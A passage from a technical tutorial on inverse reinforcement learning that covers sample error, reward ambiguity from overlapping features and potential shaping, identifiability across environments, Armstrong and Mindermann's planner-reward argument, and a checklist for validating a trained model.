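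Too few demonstrations cause random errors instead. The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for linear rewards also applies to the squared error in the weights, so four times as many paths halve the typical error. They discount errors in directions where the features hardly vary, because the data contain little information about those directions. The result still holds if no reward in the class fits the expert, but the weights then converge to the best approximation in the class.

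The standard error of the commuter's motorway weight is about 1/√(0.21n) for n trips. With 20 trips, the 95% interval runs from −1.80 to 0.11. This includes zero, so the commuter may be indifferent to motorways. With 200 trips, the interval runs from −1.15 to −0.54.

With few demonstrations, a method that infers constraints can mistake an unvisited state for a forbidden one. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) generated ten paths from each of two kinds of expert on a 6 × 6 grid with impassable water squares. Their method marks an unvisited square as forbidden if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. It found the water, but also marked several dry squares that none of the 20 paths had crossed. A square that 5% of trips cross has a 36% chance of being missed by all 20 paths.

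### What maximum entropy leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even with exact transitions and unlimited demonstrations.

Overlapping features are the easiest case to detect. In the Porto taxi study, every metre of road counted once in each of the four groups of features, so adding an amount to all the weights in one group and subtracting it from all those in another leaves every route's reward unchanged. Three of these trade-offs are independent, so the data can determine at most 11 independent combinations of the 14 weights. The trade-offs appear as zero eigenvalues in the covariance matrix of the path features. Dropping one category from each of three groups removes them. A squared penalty also gives a unique answer, but the uniqueness comes from the penalty rather than from the drivers' data.

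Potential shaping is harder to see. It takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path, the added terms cancel except for the potentials at the start and end. The starting potential is the same whichever action the agent chooses, and the potential of a final state has to be zero.

For example, an agent chooses at each step which of two rooms to be in next, with γ = 0.5. If each step spent in room 2 earns a reward of 1, room 2 has a value 1 higher than room 1, and under the causal model the agent chooses room 2 with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) = 62.2%. If Φ is 1 in room 2 and 0 in room 1, the shaped reward is 0.5 for choosing room 2 and 0 for being there, which gives the same probability. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it likes being in room 2 or going there.

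Shaping never changes the optimal policy if the reward depends on the actual next state. Many learners store only r(s, a), which averages the shaping term over the old transitions. Suppose the courier's learner has given the lay-by a potential of 1. Taking the lay-by road then earns a bonus of 0.9, and leaving the lay-by a step later brings a penalty of 1, which cancels the bonus. If roadworks divert that road around the lay-by, adding two steps, the bonus remains but the penalty disappears. The far job is then worth 3.28, less than the near job's 3.6, but the learner values it at 4.18 and chooses it.

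The third source of ambiguity is states that the demonstrations never reach. If each state has its own reward parameter, the gradient for an unvisited state is 0 − n(s), which is negative, so the learner keeps lowering the reward of states that the expert may have had no reason to visit. If states share features, the learner extrapolates from the visited ones. Gleave and Toyer point out that asking people to compare options can resolve such cases, but takes them more mental effort.

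### What another environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of rewards that fit a known maximum-causal-entropy policy. For any numbers v(s), one per state, the reward

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the policy π, with v as its soft value. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent action probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same result to work in econometrics from 2002. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have extended it to continuous states and actions. A short feature list can remove much of this freedom, because few potentials may fit its linear form.

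A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor or different transitions can determine the free numbers. In the two-room example, let the second agent have γ = 0.2. It chooses room 2 55.0% of the time if the reward is for being there, but still 62.2% of the time if the reward is for going there. Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts determine the reward up to an added constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this condition can fail when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the original reward into the same shaped reward.

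Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. If the second agent has γ = 0.49 instead of 0.2, the two explanations predict 62.0% and 62.2%. Distinguishing them at two standard errors takes about 170,000 observed choices, but only about 190 when γ = 0.2.

A known deadline can replace a second environment. Nothing comes after the last decision, so an agent that only likes being in room 2 chooses evenly, while one that likes going there still chooses it 62.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment can determine a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant, if the agent can reach every state at a common time, its possible action sequences produce sufficiently varied visit counts, and the reward at the deadline is known.

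These results assume that the expert randomises. Cao and colleagues contrast them with work by Amin and Singh, in which demonstrations in several suitably chosen environments determine a state-only reward up to both a constant and a scale factor.

Skalse and Abate extend the analysis to rewards that depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 0 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 5 and −5, so the causal model behaves identically under both pairs. If the first outcome becomes more likely, the action becomes more attractive only under the rewards of 5 and −5. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the same framework for agents who discount the future non-exponentially, as people often do.

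The reward may not need to be fully determined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the transition matrices are linearly independent across environments, transfer is guaranteed even when the reward remains ambiguous.

### Preference or irrationality

All these results assume a known link between the expert's reward and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the link a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R). The planner includes all the expert's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly must find a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

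Any reward can be part of such a pair, because some planner turns it into π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme examples:

- The planner ignores the reward and always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the previous one.

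The maximum-entropy commuter's choices also fit two opposite weights. A motorway share of 30% implies a weight of −0.847 on the motorway if the commuter is more likely to take better routes, and +0.847 if worse routes are more likely. Both explanations predict the same route probabilities on every road network, so observing more environments doesn't help. But someone choosing routes for the commuter should avoid the motorway if the weight is negative and always take it if the weight is positive.

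Hedging has limited value. Everitt and colleagues showed that any policy has some possible reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer. For example, if one of two routes is worth 1 and the other −1, but the agent doesn't know which, always taking the same route risks losing 2, while tossing a coin loses 1 on average.

Choosing the simplest pair does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any of these pairs gives π, so no pair can have a much shorter program than π. The three extreme pairs need only a few instructions beyond π, so they are close to the minimum length. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

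They also argue that a sensible pair is probably more complex than the extreme ones. For instance, it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price a person will pay. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as irrational.

This last step is open to doubt, because a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour of a complex brain. The same reasoning would seem to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, since a "law" that lists every event fits too. But these objections don't affect the argument from the flipped pair, which doesn't depend on how complex a sensible explanation is. A mistaken split does no harm to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but someone acting on another person's behalf has to decide which part is the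 reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that the observer can't infer from behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. One such assumption in maximum-entropy IRL is that better paths are more likely, which rules out the flipped commuter from the start.

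Learning the planner from data has had limited success. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that a learned planner could lead to better reward estimates than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's bias. However, replacing an exact planner with one that a neural network could learn reduced accuracy by far more than learning the bias improved it. Partial knowledge of human biases still helps. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the reward, but a less wrong one caused smaller errors. They add that these errors may not matter for imitation, where the inferred reward only has to produce the right behaviour.

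### A checklist for a finished run

1. **Compare the gradient with path enumeration.** Build an MDP small enough to list every path, with a random transition and paths of different lengths, because the 2008 passes can give wrong visit counts in both cases. Compute each path's probability directly, add up the features, and compare the total with the program's. Then raise and lower each weight by 0.001 and divide the difference between the two objective values by 0.002. For the four-route commuter at zero weights, both methods should give −0.2 for the motorway.

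2. **Measure the feature gap.** Estimate μ from freshly simulated paths and compare it with μ_E one feature at a time. With 200 trips and a share of 30%, the standard error of μ_E is 3.2 percentage points. A gap of more than twice that suggests unfinished training, too strong a penalty, or wrong transitions. Shrinking the gap far below the standard error gains little.

3. **Score held-out paths.** Compare the average log-probability with that of a simple baseline. The commuter's model scores −1.304 and four equally likely routes score −1.386, so the two feature totals improve the forecast only slightly. Rusu and colleagues also compared whole paths. They trained on 18 visitors' walks through a museum gallery, used four for validation, and simulated ten walks from the start of each of the last four. Their best model had 15 reward parameters and came closer to the real walks than a neural network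 with 1,601, although four test walks are few. If the reward is meant for new drivers, the test set should contain drivers who are absent from the training set.

4. **Solve again with changed transitions.** Rusu and colleagues moved the objects on their grid to make four new environments, then measured how much value the learned policy lost under the true reward. Outside a simulator the true reward is unknown, but the user can close a road, solve again, and ask someone who knows the task whether the new plan makes sense. The formula of Cao and colleagues supplies other rewards that fit the same policy, one for each choice of v. If several plausible ones lead to the same plan on the new map, the choice between them doesn't matter there. If they disagree, as the courier's rewards of (4, 5) and (0, 5) did after the diversion, the user needs demonstrations from the new map.
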